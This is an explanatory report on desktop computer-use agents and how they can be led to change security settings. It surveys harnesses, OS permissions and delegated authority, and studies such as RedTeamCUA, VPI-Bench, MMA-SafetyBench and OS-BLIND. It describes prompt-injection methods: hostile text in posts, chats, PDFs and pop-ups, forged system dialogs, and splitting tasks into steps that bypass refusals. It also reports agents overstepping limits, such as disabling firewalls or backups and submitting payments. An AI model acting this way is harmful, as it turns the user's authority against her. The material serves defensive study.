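# Computer-use agents on the desktop: how they can be led to change security settings, and how their permissions are limited

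## How desktop agents work and what settings they can reach

A computer-use agent is an AI system that sees a computer's screen and acts through its mouse and keyboard. The user describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent carries it out through the same windows, menus and buttons that a person would use. Programs need no special interface for automation, so the agent can operate even old or obscure ones. It can also change the settings of those programs and of the operating system. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, that a chatbot's mistake usually remains text, while the same mistake in live software can delete a file, leak a secret or leave a lasting misconfiguration.

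By late 2026 several large companies offered such agents for ordinary desktop computers. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* describes a plugin named Computer that gives the ChatGPT desktop app this ability. The same app includes the coding agent Codex, which OpenAI says can operate "a macOS or Windows app by seeing, clicking, and typing". Anthropic's Claude does the same on both systems, in Cowork (a mode for handing over whole tasks) and in the programming tool Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, the feature is a beta for individual subscribers. Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub (2026) opened a public preview of computer use for its Copilot assistant on macOS and Windows on October 1, 2026. Google announced computer use for its Gemini app on November 19, in *Let Gemini tackle repetitive chores on your Mac* (Friedman, 2026). That release covers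 only paying subscribers in the United States, as Deutscher (2026) reported in *Google adds computer use capabilities to Gemini’s Mac app*, but it can perform dozens of actions in sequence in a background window while the user does something else. According to Deutscher, Meta had also recently launched an agent, Muse, whose Mac version can interact with local apps and data.

### The cycle of screenshot and action

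The model inside an agent cannot operate a computer directly. It takes in text and images and returns text, and an ordinary program, which developers call a harness, carries out the actions that the text specifies. OpenAI's developer guide *Computer use* describes the cycle. The harness sends the model a task, and the model returns one or more actions. The harness carries them out in order, then sends back a new screenshot. The cycle repeats until the model returns no further action. The available actions are click, double-click, move, drag, scroll, type, press a key, wait, and request a screenshot. Google Cloud's *Computer Use model and tool* describes the same cycle for Gemini models and adds that the cycle can end early because of an error, a safety filter or because the user stops it.

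A Mac user whose menu bar program shows how busy the processor is might find that the figures flicker, and ask an agent to make them update every ten seconds instead of every two. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI* includes nearly the same sample task. The model first requests a screenshot, finds the program's icon in it, and returns a click at those coordinates. The next screenshot shows an open menu, and the model returns a click on "Preferences". This opens a window with a slider set to two seconds. The model returns a drag to the right, and a new screenshot shows the label at ten. Since the label matches the request, the model returns a short message to the user and no more actions. The cycle would be the same if the slider set how many minutes pass before the screen locks.

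This cycle can go wrong when screenshots are shrunk or out of date. Claude Code shrinks every screenshot before the model receives it, from 3456 by 2234 pixels to about 1372 by 887 on a 16-inch MacBook Pro. Anthropic advises users to enlarge text or controls that become too small to read. A harness that shrinks images must also convert the model's coordinates back to the real screen, or clicks will land in the wrong place. When a model returns several actions in one batch, a window may move or a permission prompt may appear before the later ones run, so the screenshot they were based on may be out of date. Some agents therefore also read the text and labels that programs expose to assistive software such as screen readers. GitHub's Copilot, for example, takes in this "accessible app content" along with the visual screen.

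In their survey, Chen and colleagues write the agent as a policy π(aₜ | hₜ, oₜ, g, c), a rule for choosing an action a at step t based on the agent's internal state h, its latest observation o, the user's goal g and a set of constraints c. The observation is always partial, since much of a computer's state is hidden or out of date at any moment. The formula separates the user's goal from the contents of the screen, but they are much harder to keep apart in a working agent because the model has to interpret both. Chen and colleagues note that one stream of observations can mix the user's intent with harmless interface text, deceptive prompts and output that an attacker controls.

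Prompt injection exploits that mixture. The term means text or images that the agent reads while working and follows as if they were its user's instructions. They can appear in a web page, a PDF, an email, a calendar invitation, a chat message or the output of another tool. OpenAI describes several forms, including extra instructions inserted into a page and interface elements that pretend to be messages from the user or the system. The attacker only needs a way to put words or pictures where the agent will read them, not access to the computer or a malicious program on it. OpenAI's rule for developers is that only direct instructions from the user count as permission, however urgent the text on the screen may look, but a model still has to apply that rule correctly at every step, to content that someone may have written to defeat it. The same change to a setting can also happen without prompt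 injection, when a user asks for something harmful or an agent misreads the screen.

### Why makers keep the screen for last

Makers do not want their agents to click through windows if there is another way. Many apps offer an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that other programs can call directly, and a connector links the agent to it. In Cowork, Claude first looks for a connector, then tries a browser, and uses the desktop's screen only when neither works. Anthropic explains that fetching messages through a connection to the workplace chat service Slack, for example, takes seconds, while finding them through Slack's windows takes much longer and goes wrong more often. Claude Code follows a similar order, and Anthropic calls computer use the "broadest and slowest" of its methods. OpenAI's *Computer Use*, the documentation for Codex, also tells users to prefer a plugin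 or a server that follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools.

Agents use screen control for whatever has no such link. GitHub's example is "legacy and GUI-only software", meaning older programs and those with only a graphical user interface. Settings often fall into this group, because a company may publish commands for reading messages or creating documents but none for the switches in its preferences window. OpenAI lists "changing app settings that require clicking through a UI" among the good uses of computer use, and its newer page for the ChatGPT app also gives changing an app setting as an example. An agent that changes a setting is therefore doing something its maker advertises. Banning all such changes would remove a function people want, so any safeguard has to distinguish acceptable changes from unacceptable ones.

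A connector is not safer in every respect. Chen and colleagues explain that a single high-level command is often easier to log and audit than a string of clicks, but it can also have more direct power over files, networks or running programs, so one mistake does more damage. A click means little by itself but may still confirm a destructive action. Working through the screen makes an agent more general, because it can try to use almost anything visible, including controls whose designers assumed that a person would read the words beside them.

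### What the agent needs from macOS

On a Mac, the user must grant the agent's program the Screen Recording permission before it can see the display, and the Accessibility permission before it can click, type and scroll. OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub all name these two permissions. macOS offers the Accessibility permission to assistive software so that it can operate other programs for people who cannot easily use a mouse or keyboard, and an agent needs the same ability.

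Apple's *Allow accessibility apps to access your Mac* explains that when a third-party app tries to control the computer through accessibility features, an alert appears and the user must switch on the permission under Privacy & Security. Apple advises people to grant it only to apps they know and trust, because it also gives access to contacts, calendars and other information. The permission applies to the agent's whole program, whether the task involves fonts or passwords, and stays on until someone turns it off. The makers, not macOS, add a separate layer of approvals in which the user chooses which applications the agent may see and operate.

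App approvals also do not fully limit what an agent's actions can affect. Anthropic warns that computer use has no sandbox (an isolated environment) between Claude and the user's applications. If Claude clicks a link in an approved mail program, the link may open in Chrome even if the user never approved Chrome. Anthropic can keep Claude from seeing the Chrome window, but it cannot stop the link from opening. What an agent can reach therefore depends on what the approved applications can trigger and on the permissions of the operating-system account in which it runs. This is normally the user's own account, though Windows can also provide a separate one.

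### Four kinds of setting

A setting is a stored choice in an application, account or operating system that stays in effect until someone changes it. Font sizes and passwords are both settings, so it helps to sort settings by the effect of an unwanted change.

| Kind of setting | Examples | Effect of an unwanted change |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary preferences | Update interval, text size, default folder | An annoyance that the user will probably notice |
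| Security protections | Screen lock, firewall, virtual private network (VPN) | A weaker defence, often with nothing visible to show for it |
| Account credentials and recovery details | Account password, computer password, recovery email address | The user loses the account, or someone else gains it |
| Grants of access | Sharing settings, account permissions, API keys, the Accessibility permission itself | Another person or program can go on reading or acting |

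OpenAI makes similar distinctions in its advice to developers. It says the user should take over for the final step of changing a password, and the agent should ask immediately before each change to account permissions, sharing settings, API keys, VPNs or the operating system's security settings. However, the agent may accept a browser's permission prompt without asking again if the user's original request explicitly allowed it. Such a permission may only let a site show notifications, but it may also give the site access to the camera or the user's location.

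The categories sort settings by their consequences, which a screenshot does not show. A checkbox for a colour theme and one for a security warning look alike, take the same click and may sit in the same window. Chen and colleagues treat it as a defining feature of the field that a small icon or checkbox can have consequences out of proportion to its size. Some settings also fit two categories. The delay before a password manager locks itself affects both the user's convenience and the protection against whoever sits down at the computer next. An agent told to make a program "less annoying" could lengthen that delay in good faith, with no attacker involved. The label on a control is seldom enough to show which category it belongs to, so the agent, or a program that checks the agent's actions, has to know what the control does.

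### Desktop agents and browser agents

A browser agent runs the same cycle of observation and action, but only inside a web browser. The ChatGPT app has both kinds of agent. Its Computer plugin operates desktop programs, its Browser plugin works in a browser built into the app, and its Chrome plugin works in the user's regular browser, including sites where the user is already signed in. The built-in browser keeps its own state, but OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* lists sign-in, password management and extensions among its features, so even an agent confined to the browser can work close to stored passwords. Anthropic separates the two more sharply in Claude Code, where the desktop agent may view a browser window but not click in it, and Claude in Chrome handles web tasks.

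The distinction between browser and desktop agents matters when weighing the evidence, because the best-documented takeover of a password manager involved a browser agent. But both kinds share the underlying weakness: a model chooses the next action based on a mixture of instructions and outside content. OpenAI gives developers the same warning about untrusted content for both. An experiment in which a browser agent follows instructions on a web page is therefore good reason to suspect that a desktop agent might follow instructions in an email.

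The attack success rates that researchers usually report carry over much less well between browser and desktop agents. This rate is the share of test attempts in which the agent carried out the attacker's goal, and it depends on what the agent reads and what it can do. A browser agent often receives a page's underlying structure as well as its picture, so it may take in different text from a desktop agent that works from screenshots alone. It also works on pages that strangers wrote, whereas a desktop agent's exposure to such content depends on the programs its user opens. The possible damage differs too, because a browser agent can change the settings of a web account but normally can't reach those of the operating system. Chen and colleagues accordingly describe untrusted content as the main strain on web agents, and the mixing of the interface with account authority as the main strain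 on desktop agents.

Differences in skill also make the agents harder to compare. In October 2025 Google released a computer-use model that beat its rivals on several tests of web and mobile control, but the company said it had not optimized the model for controlling a desktop operating system, as Neowin's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model outperforms leading alternatives on multiple AI benchmarks* reported. Its successor, Gemini 3.5 Flash, works across browsers, phones and desktops, according to Quiros in *Introducing computer use in Gemini 3.5 Flash*. An agent that cannot navigate a settings window cannot change the settings there for either an attacker or its user. A low attack success rate on the desktop may therefore reflect a lack of skill more than resistance to attack, and it could rise as the agent improves.

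## Delegated authority: why the computer takes the agent's clicks for the user's

When a computer-use agent clicks a checkbox in a settings window, the program that owns the window receives only the click, not the user's request or the emails and web pages the agent has just read. The program and the operating system can check who is logged in and what that account may do, but not whether the user wants the change. This gap does little harm when the person who logged in is using the mouse, because clicking on something is fairly good evidence of wanting it. An agent's click is much weaker evidence, because something the agent read may have prompted it.

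*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) uses "authenticate" for verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and "authorize" for granting access. It calls the holder of that access a "principal", which in practice is usually a user account. It defines an unauthorized change as one that goes against the desire of whoever controls the information, so a change can pass every check on the computer and still be unauthorized.

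An agent that works inside its user's account or signed-in session can do what the user can do there. This is its delegated authority, and the problems it causes existed before AI.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates programmers' code into a form the machine can run, in a system directory. The compiler recorded statistics about its own use in a file there, so the staff gave it a licence to write to that directory. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to overwrite that file, but the operating system checked the compiler's licence and let the compiler overwrite it, destroying the billing information.

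Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds fault with each. The compiler could not refuse to write in other people's directories, because users often had good reason to send output there. A special rule for the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have had to extend it for each new one. The code was correct when written, and became wrong when the compiler received its extra licence. Hardy argues that the compiler ran "with authority stemming from two sources", its user and its licence, and could not specify which one it was using for a given file.

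His remedy is the capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. A user who wants debugging output gives the compiler a capability for the file that should receive it, and nobody can give a capability they do not hold. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk prove that the two kinds of system are fundamentally different, not just two notations for the same permissions.

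A computer-use agent is a similar kind of deputy, but it may lend a user's authority to a stranger, whereas the Tymshare compiler lent its own authority to a user. The agent may also take direction from anything it reads, while the compiler could be misdirected only through the file name. Unlike a capability, a click only specifies a position on the screen, and the right to act comes separately, from the session. In *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents*, Jones, Severi and colleagues (2025) draw the same parallel and argue that these agents make the classic problem worse because perception, reasoning and action all happen under one shared identity.

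### Least privilege

If confusion is hard to rule out, the deputy can at least be given less power. The principle of least privilege comes from work on Multics, an early multi-user system. According to *Security Design Principles* (2012), Saltzer listed five design principles from that work in 1974, and a year later he and Schroeder expanded the article into their tutorial, which has eight. Under least privilege, every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder give mainly practical reasons: accidents do less damage, and there are fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege.

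Another of the eight principles, complete mediation, requires the system to check every access to every object. They note that this implies "a foolproof method of identifying the source of every request". The computer can trace an agent's click only as far as the account.

Least privilege is also harder to apply to an agent than to an ordinary app. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, point out that an app does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can list the permissions in advance, whereas an agent's job isn't set until the user types it. In their example, a user tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent needs to open that page and write in the comment box, but needs no other access to the user's session. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue,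 the agent needs different permissions. The macOS Accessibility permission, by contrast, stays the same whatever the task. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that even well-fitted permissions are not enough when agents can combine them or approve one another's.

### The argument from delegated authority

Put together, these ideas give a short argument for why text on a screen can endanger a computer's settings.

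1. The computer accepts actions that arrive in a signed-in session, whoever or whatever decided on them.
2. The agent acts inside its user's session.
3. The agent cannot reliably tell its user's wishes from other text that it reads.
4. So anyone who can put text in front of the agent may be able to use part of the user's authority.

The conclusion says "may" and "part" because each premise has exceptions, some of them large.

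### Prompts reserved for a person

On Windows, a program can produce keystrokes and clicks with the SendInput function. Microsoft's *SendInput function (winuser.h)* explains that these events go into the keyboard or mouse input stream. Raymond Chen (2010), in *How do I simulate input without SendInput?*, calls the function a "backdoor" into the channel that real keyboard and mouse drivers use to report what a person has done. For most windows, the computer therefore treats simulated input like a person's.

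Windows deliberately blocks some simulated input. Each running program has an integrity level, a measure of how far the system trusts it. A program can send simulated input to programs at its own level, as Microsoft's *User Account Control* notes, or at a lower level, but not to programs at a higher one. An agent with ordinary rights therefore can't click in a program that runs with administrator rights, but it can click in the user's browser or mail program, which normally run at the agent's own level.

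A stronger barrier appears when a program asks for administrator rights. Microsoft's *How User Account Control works* explains that, by default, Windows dims the screen and shows the prompt on a "secure desktop" that only Windows processes can access. An administrator answers yes or no, while a standard user has to enter an administrator's credentials. Settings in the same window can require different rights. For example, a standard user can change the time zone but needs administrator rights to change the system time. According to an older Microsoft page on accessibility software, the barrier is meant to keep malicious software from simulating the user's answer. The page also describes an exception for signed accessibility programs that declare a need to reach protected windows. Users can weaken the barrier by choosing the "Never notify" setting, which makes Windows approve an administrator's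 requests without showing a prompt.

Microsoft has designed a stricter version called *Administrator protection*. The user would confirm each administrative action through Windows Hello, the system's identity check, and the approved program would run under a hidden, separate account whose rights end when the program closes. Microsoft listed the feature in an October 2025 update, then reverted it and postponed the rollout.

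Apple's own rules followed a security failure. In 2017 the security researcher Patrick Wardle showed that a malicious app could extract passwords from Keychain, the macOS password store. According to iMore's *Apple mitigates macOS Keychain vulnerability*, an app could get past the access prompt with a simulated click, and Apple fixed this by making the prompt require the user's password. The following year three Apple engineers, Martel, Yancey and Jacobson (2018), explained in *Your Apps and the Future of macOS Security* why the company could not keep fixing dialogs one at a time. The security of macOS depends on the user's decisions, so the system has to distinguish a person's decision from "software driving the UI on their behalf", and such decisions had spread throughout the system. Starting with Mojave, macOS would accept simulated input only from programs that the user had approved to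 control the interface and "effectively impersonate them".

That rule works well against a program nobody approved, but it does little about an agent, because the user approved the impersonation when setting the agent up. The remaining safeguard is the password. Apple's *Change Privacy & Security Advanced settings on Mac* lists an option to require an administrator's password for system-wide settings, but some Macs may not enforce it. STIG Viewer's *The macOS system must require an administrator password to modify systemwide preferences* (2026) reproduces a rule from a security guide for macOS 26 that organizations should configure this requirement. The rule has a severity of "high".

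Some changes therefore require more than a signed-in session, and an agent without the administrator's password should fail at some of the most dangerous ones. But these barriers protect the operating system. Applications and websites have their own settings, such as the delay before a password manager locks, the sharing options of a folder and the recovery address of an email account, and changing these normally brings up no system prompt. Where a prompt does appear, it names the program requesting more rights, not the text that led the agent there, so a user who has just asked for help installing a printer may well approve it.

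### Agents with accounts of their own

Windows can give an agent an account separate from its user's, which makes the agent easier to restrict and its actions easier to attribute to it. Jones and colleagues tested OpenAI's Operator, a browser agent that worked without that separation, on a deceptive page. The user had asked for a summary of the latest blog post, but the click that should have opened the blog submitted a simulated payment on another site, where the user was signed in. In the logs, the click was indistinguishable from one the user had made. OpenAI has since added mitigations, but Jones and colleagues reproduced the same classes of weakness in several other agents.

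If the agent has its own account, the computer's log could at least be used to identify which actions were the agent's. But an agent can do little with an empty account. A user who wants her calendar tidied has to give the agent access to it, and if the agent uses her login, the calendar service treats its actions as hers, whichever account the operating system has on record. A separate account limits how much an agent can lose or damage, but it does not help the agent work out whose instructions to follow. Hardy's compiler had its own authority, separate from the user's, and the user misdirected that authority.

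### Better models

The most promising objection is that models are getting better at ignoring injected text. If they became good enough at this, the argument's third premise would be false, no matter how much authority the agent had.

Christodorescu and colleagues reply that a safeguard inside a model works only with some probability. If one correctly refused 99% of the time, they note, attackers could still exploit the remaining 1%. The figure is hypothetical, and the next section gives measured rates, but with such a safeguard, an attacker whose text reached a thousand agents would expect about ten to comply. A 1% error rate would be excellent for sorting photographs but may be far too high for changing an account's recovery details.

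In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) treat the model as an untrusted user. An operating system should stay secure even when a user falls for a phishing email, and they want the software around a model to meet the same standard. They examined four agents that run on a user's own computer and work through files, commands and online services. All four put trusted and untrusted text into the same context, which is the text the model uses to choose its next step. Pirch and colleagues also judge that models fully resistant to prompt injection are out of reach for the foreseeable future. That forecast may date quickly, but their case for limits outside the model doesn't depend on it. Even if better models make successful injections rarer, limits on authority are still useful because they reduce what an injection can do.

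Some outside text should change what an agent does, such as the documentation for a tool it has to operate, so having the model ignore every instruction that did not come from the user would not be enough either. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent that is summarizing a GitLab issue, finds that the issue depends on another, and summarizes both. They distinguish such useful adjustments from prompt injection by the source of the text that prompted the change and by how far the change goes.

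### The same click from three requests

Suppose a laptop has a backup program that copies new files to the cloud all day, and an agent clicks the checkbox that turns it off. In each of the following cases, the session is the same and the account has permission to make the change.

In one case the user wrote, "Turn off automatic backups until I'm back from my trip." She asked for this specific change, so the agent's click carries out her decision, even if it is unwise. The agent could still go wrong by leaving backups off after she returns, or by changing options in the same window that she didn't mention.

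In another, she wrote, "Make my laptop faster." Turning off backups or closing forty browser tabs might do that. No attacker is involved, so even a perfect defence against prompt injection would make no difference. Her request doesn't specify which changes she permits. She probably wants speed without losing protection, but she did not say so, and no permission system has a record of it. By Saltzer and Schroeder's definition, turning off backups is unauthorized if she would object to it. A cautious agent would close the tabs and ask her about the backups.

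In the last case, she asked for a summary of a PDF that contained an instruction to turn backups off. The instruction came from the document's author, and changing a setting goes well beyond summarizing. Both its source and its scope make it prompt injection, even if the author meant it as honest advice to human readers. The case is harder to judge if she wrote, "Follow the setup guide in this PDF," because she has then given the document some of her authority, though only for the setup. If the guide is for a printer, her request covers installing a driver but probably not turning off her backups.

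## How agents are led to act against their user's wishes

An agent can make an unwanted change to a setting because of hostile content, a harmful request from the user, or its own error or overreach on an ordinary request. In the backup example, the agent turned off a protection in one case because of an instruction in a PDF, and in another because it read too much into "Make my laptop faster."

Injected instructions, harmful requests from the user, and the agent's own mistakes, such as clicking the wrong switch, each need a separate remedy, because a model that avoids one problem can still have another. Some of the highest published failure rates combine these causes, so they show that an agent is unsafe in some way, but not how easily a stranger could take control of it.

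In *RiOSWorld*, Yang, Shao and colleagues sorted 492 risky tasks by the source of the risk. In 254 tasks, the risk came from the agent's surroundings, such as a phishing site, a fake login page, a pop-up or misleading text on the screen. In the other 238, it came from the user's instruction. Some of these users meant harm, for example by asking for malicious code, while others were careless, for example by telling the agent to publish a project that contained secret keys. The team tested ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on a virtual computer. On average, the models caused the harmful result in 60.3% of the tasks where the risk came from the surroundings and 59.1% of those where it came from the user.

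Yang and colleagues ran candidate tasks repeatedly, kept mostly those that often triggered the risk, and simplified some triggers because the agents were not very capable. Their figures therefore do not estimate how often agents cause harm in ordinary use, and the near-tie between the two sources of risk may also reflect the choice of tasks.

The division between risks from users and hostile content is less clear than the totals make it look. Yang and colleagues count 23 tasks involving files with wrong or malicious instructions as risks from users, but if the user's coworker wrote the file, the task would fit equally well under hostile content. Pop-ups are also hard to classify. The agents usually tried to close them but often missed the small X and clicked the pop-up itself, so the attack worked because they clicked inaccurately, not because they followed the pop-up's instructions.

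### Why text on a screen can redirect an agent

According to *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025), computer-use agents are vulnerable because the model cannot reliably tell trusted instructions from untrusted data. Developers can label the user's request and train the model to prioritize it, but this is a learned tendency that may fail on text unlike the training data.

An agent also has to follow some of what it reads, such as the installation steps on a help page that the user has chosen. It is therefore most likely to follow an attacker's text when that text looks like another step in the task.

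*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect with a browser agent that ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agent attempted the attacker's goal in 96.67% of cases when the user had asked it to reply to emails, but in only 16.67% when the user had asked for just a summary. Replying already involves writing and sending messages, so an injected request to send something fits the task, whereas a summary requires no such action. By the same reasoning, an agent that is configuring a computer may be easier to lead into choosing a bad setting than one that is reading the news, though *VPI-Bench* did not test that.

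Where the text appears also seems to matter. Liao and colleagues found that the same attacks succeeded more often in a workplace chat than on a public forum or in a shared file. They suggest that agents may trust a direct message more than a stranger's comment, and that sending data is normal in a chat. Their experiment does not separate these explanations.

A forged system dialog can mislead an agent that works from screenshots, because the forgery can look exactly like a real dialog. The operating system tracks which program drew each window, but the screenshot does not include that information. *MMA-SafetyBench* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) inserted forged dialogs into 209 desktop cases. GPT-5 chose to click the attacker's button in 75.1% of them, Gemini 3 Pro in 73.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 42.6%.

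Two features of that test favoured the attacker. Cui and colleagues examined a recording of the task to choose when each dialog would appear, which an attacker who can only post a comment could not do. Some of their standard prompts also told the agents to deal with dialogs on their own, so the researchers repeated the test with neutral prompts that told the agents to treat anything on the screen as evidence, not as a higher-priority instruction. The rates fell, but only to 67.0%, 65.1% and 37.3%.

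### Experiments with hostile text

For their main experiment, Liao and colleagues connected a virtual Ubuntu desktop to private copies of a file-sharing service, a discussion forum and a workplace chat. This let an agent read a website and then act on the computer, as desktop agents do, without harming anyone. The researchers paired each of nine ordinary requests, such as installing a program with the help of a forum post, with each of 24 goals an attacker might have. They wrote four versions of each pair, for a total of 864 cases.

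The imagined attacker could write only where such sites normally allow it, in a comment, a direct message or a shared file, and had no access to the computer, the agent or the user's request. However, the injected text always concerned the task the user had requested, so the rates were measured under conditions that favoured the attack.

The agents started on the page containing the hostile text, because an agent that never found the page would have seemed to resist the attack. A program checked the computer for the result the attacker wanted, and GPT-4o judged from the record of each run whether the agent had tried to produce it. Each case ran three times, and the attack counted as successful if it succeeded in any run.

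| Agent on the virtual desktop | Attempted the attacker's goal | Completed it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 66.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer-use version | 74.4% | 31.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer-use version | 64.4% | 42.9% |
| Operator, with every confirmation granted | 47.8% | 30.9% |
| Operator | 14.1% | 7.6% |

In this experiment, Operator, normally a browser agent, controlled the whole desktop. It paused for confirmation before critical actions and when it detected a possible injection. Liao and colleagues assumed that an attentive person would stop the attack at that point. When they assumed that the person approved everything, the attack success rate rose from 7.6% to 30.9%. Most of Operator's advantage over the Claude agents depended on someone reading its confirmation requests.

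The researchers also ran a more realistic version in which agents started from the beginning of the task and had to find the page themselves. In the 2026 edition of the study, which includes newer models, attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 38 of 46 cases (83%) and against Claude Opus 4.6 in 25 of 50 (50%). These results show that strong attacks could work from start to finish, but the percentages do not apply to the full set of 864 cases, because Liao and colleagues had picked the 50 with the highest success rates against the earlier agents.

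Attacks also succeeded against Claude 3.7 Sonnet in exactly half of these cases, but the rest failed for very different reasons than with Opus 4.6. Of the 25 attacks that failed against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 15 failed because the agent never reached the right page, seven because it could not finish the attacker's task, and three because it ignored the text. It recognized none of them as attacks. Opus 4.6 reached the hostile text every time, and its reasoning identified the injection in all 25 cases where the attack failed. Opus 4.5 had done so in only three. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the agent kept its skill and became much better at recognizing attacks, whereas the earlier rise in attack success from 50% to 83% came with greater skill at finding pages and finishing tasks.

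Cao and colleagues tested hostile instructions visible on the screen. They built 306 test cases on imitations of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email service. The instructions appeared in pop-up advertisements on the shopping, travel and news sites, and in ordinary messages on Messenger and the email service. A person watching would usually have noticed them, but the researchers assumed that the user had handed over the task and left.

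Desktop agents carried out the attacker's goal in up to 51% of cases on a single site, and browser agents in up to 100%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was tested as both, completed 31.7% of attacks on the Amazon copy as a desktop agent and 100% as a browser agent, but on the Messenger copy it completed 46.2% as a desktop agent and 16.7% as a browser agent. Cao and colleagues credit the lower desktop rates on some sites to protections that Anthropic built into its computer-use system. The attacks also differed, because the desktop agents had to act on local files and commands and the browser agents on files in Google Drive.

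As of late 2026, newer models have replaced all of these. Liao and colleagues point out that Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models, already described training and detection against injection for the Claude 4 and 4.5 generations. The 83% result came despite such measures. The improvement in Opus 4.6 suggests that later models may do better still, but one model's rate cannot be assumed to hold for the next.

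Some evidence on slightly newer models comes from agents that type commands into a text terminal instead of using the graphical desktop. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in such agents, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Attacks succeeded in 19.6% of runs on average, with rates for individual models ranging from 3.2% to 41.9%. Scores on a general test of knowledge and reasoning predicted resistance only weakly. The paper also cites a 2026 experiment by Dziemian and colleagues in which attacks succeeded against all 13 models tested.

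### Attempting a goal and completing it

Cao and colleagues counted any action towards an attacker's goal as an attempt, and counted the goal as completed only if the agent took every step needed to produce the attacker's intended result. Three language models judged each test record by majority vote. In a sample of 100 records, their verdicts matched human labels 98% of the time for attempts and 95% of the time for completions.

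The difference between attempting an attack and completing it is clearest in UI-TARS, a small model trained specifically to operate graphical interfaces. It attempted 78.95% of the attacks on the Amazon copy and completed none. In one case on the messaging site, it generated a plan to search some notes for the user's bank account number but never opened any notes. Counting only completed attacks would make UI-TARS look perfectly safe, although it was easy to misdirect.

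Whether an agent completes an attack it attempts also depends on how long the task is. On the file-sharing site, GPT-4o attempted to leak data in 73.3% of the relevant cases measured by Liao and colleagues but never succeeded, because it had to find a file, copy the contents and send them somewhere. When the goal was to delete or alter something on the computer, it attempted the task in 94.0% of cases and completed it in 90.7%. Many changes to settings are just as short. Switching off a protection may take only one command or a few clicks, so an agent's mistakes are less likely to prevent it than to prevent data theft.

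An incomplete attack can still do damage. If an attacker wants an agent to upload a file and then delete it, an agent that stops after the upload has already leaked the data. Similarly, an agent might turn off a firewall and then fail at the next step, leaving it off.

Studies define a successful attack differently, so their rates may not be comparable. Cui and colleagues count an attack as successful when the model chooses a click inside the forged button, whether or not a real click would have changed anything. Their wider measure adds cases in which the model accepted the hostile instruction but missed the button, and cases in which it abandoned the user's task. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the desktop, this raises the rate from 42.6% to 79.0%. The other common term, "attempt rate", can be broader than it sounds. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) counts an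 attempt whenever the agent proceeds without explicitly refusing, even if it never shows any sign of a harmful aim.

### Harmless requests that end in harm

OS-BLIND, a benchmark by Ding and colleagues, contains 300 tasks in which the user asks for nothing wrong. The danger comes from the situation or from the result of doing what the user asked. An agent might enter personal details on a fake website, forward a document that contains passwords, or run a program whose description conceals its purpose. Opening a fake website counted as harm only if the agent also submitted the user's details.

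On a virtual Ubuntu desktop, Claude Sonnet 4.5 caused harm in at least one of three runs on 73.0% of the tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so on 48.0%. Most of the other systems, including all the open-source models, exceeded 90%. The rates dropped substantially when Ding and colleagues rewrote the requests to be openly malicious, which suggests that the models recognized harm more readily when it was explicit in the request than when it arose from the situation.

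When the Claude models refused a task, they nearly always did so at the first step. Once they had started, they rarely reconsidered. An early check is of little use if the dangerous part appears later. For example, an agent fixing a printer may open several harmless windows before it reaches one that prompts it to weaken a security setting.

The records of individual runs show several ways in which the agents failed:

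- Sometimes an agent never looked. Both Claude models ran setup programs from software projects without opening them, because the accompanying instructions seemed respectable.
- Sometimes an agent had the relevant facts and went ahead anyway. Opus 4.5 identified a website as a gambling site and then wrote a guide to making money there.
- In other cases success depended on seeing through a disguise. When a user asked for two programs to be removed from the desktop's favourites, a fake window demanded authorization for the change. Opus 4.5 recognized the fake in all three runs and finished the job, while Sonnet 4.5 clicked "Authorize" every time.

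Dividing the work among several models raised the rate of harm from 73.0% to 92.7% in one system, where a planning model broke each request into small steps and Sonnet 4.5 carried them out on the screen. To find out why, Ding and colleagues retested Sonnet 4.5 on 43 tasks that it had refused when working alone but that the combined system had carried out. It caused harm on 27.9% of them when given the user's original request and on 79.1% when given the list of small steps. A step such as "clear the second checkbox" reveals little about the purpose of the whole task, so the model carrying it out has less basis for refusing.

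In many OS-BLIND tasks, however, an attacker wrote the fake website or the misleading email. In one, the user asks the agent to open an email from the security team and run the command in it, and the command disables the firewall. The user's request gives the email some authority, much as in the earlier case of the PDF setup guide, and the agent fails to notice that the command does something she would not want. The overall rate therefore reflects both hostile content and the agent's poor judgment, and it does not show how much each contributes.

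Ding and colleagues describe two other sets of tests that deal more closely with the agent's own errors. AutoElicit-Bench tests for harmful behaviour that arises from ordinary requests with no attacker involved. BLIND-ACT covers agents that carry on when the context gives them reason to stop, the request is ambiguous, or the goal is contradictory. The request to make a laptop faster belongs with these cases.

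### How much of the evidence concerns settings

Most of these experiments involve files, messages and leaked data. A small share of the tasks weaken a security setting or alter an account, and some studies do not list these tasks separately.

| Study | Kind of agent | Tasks closest to security or account settings | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
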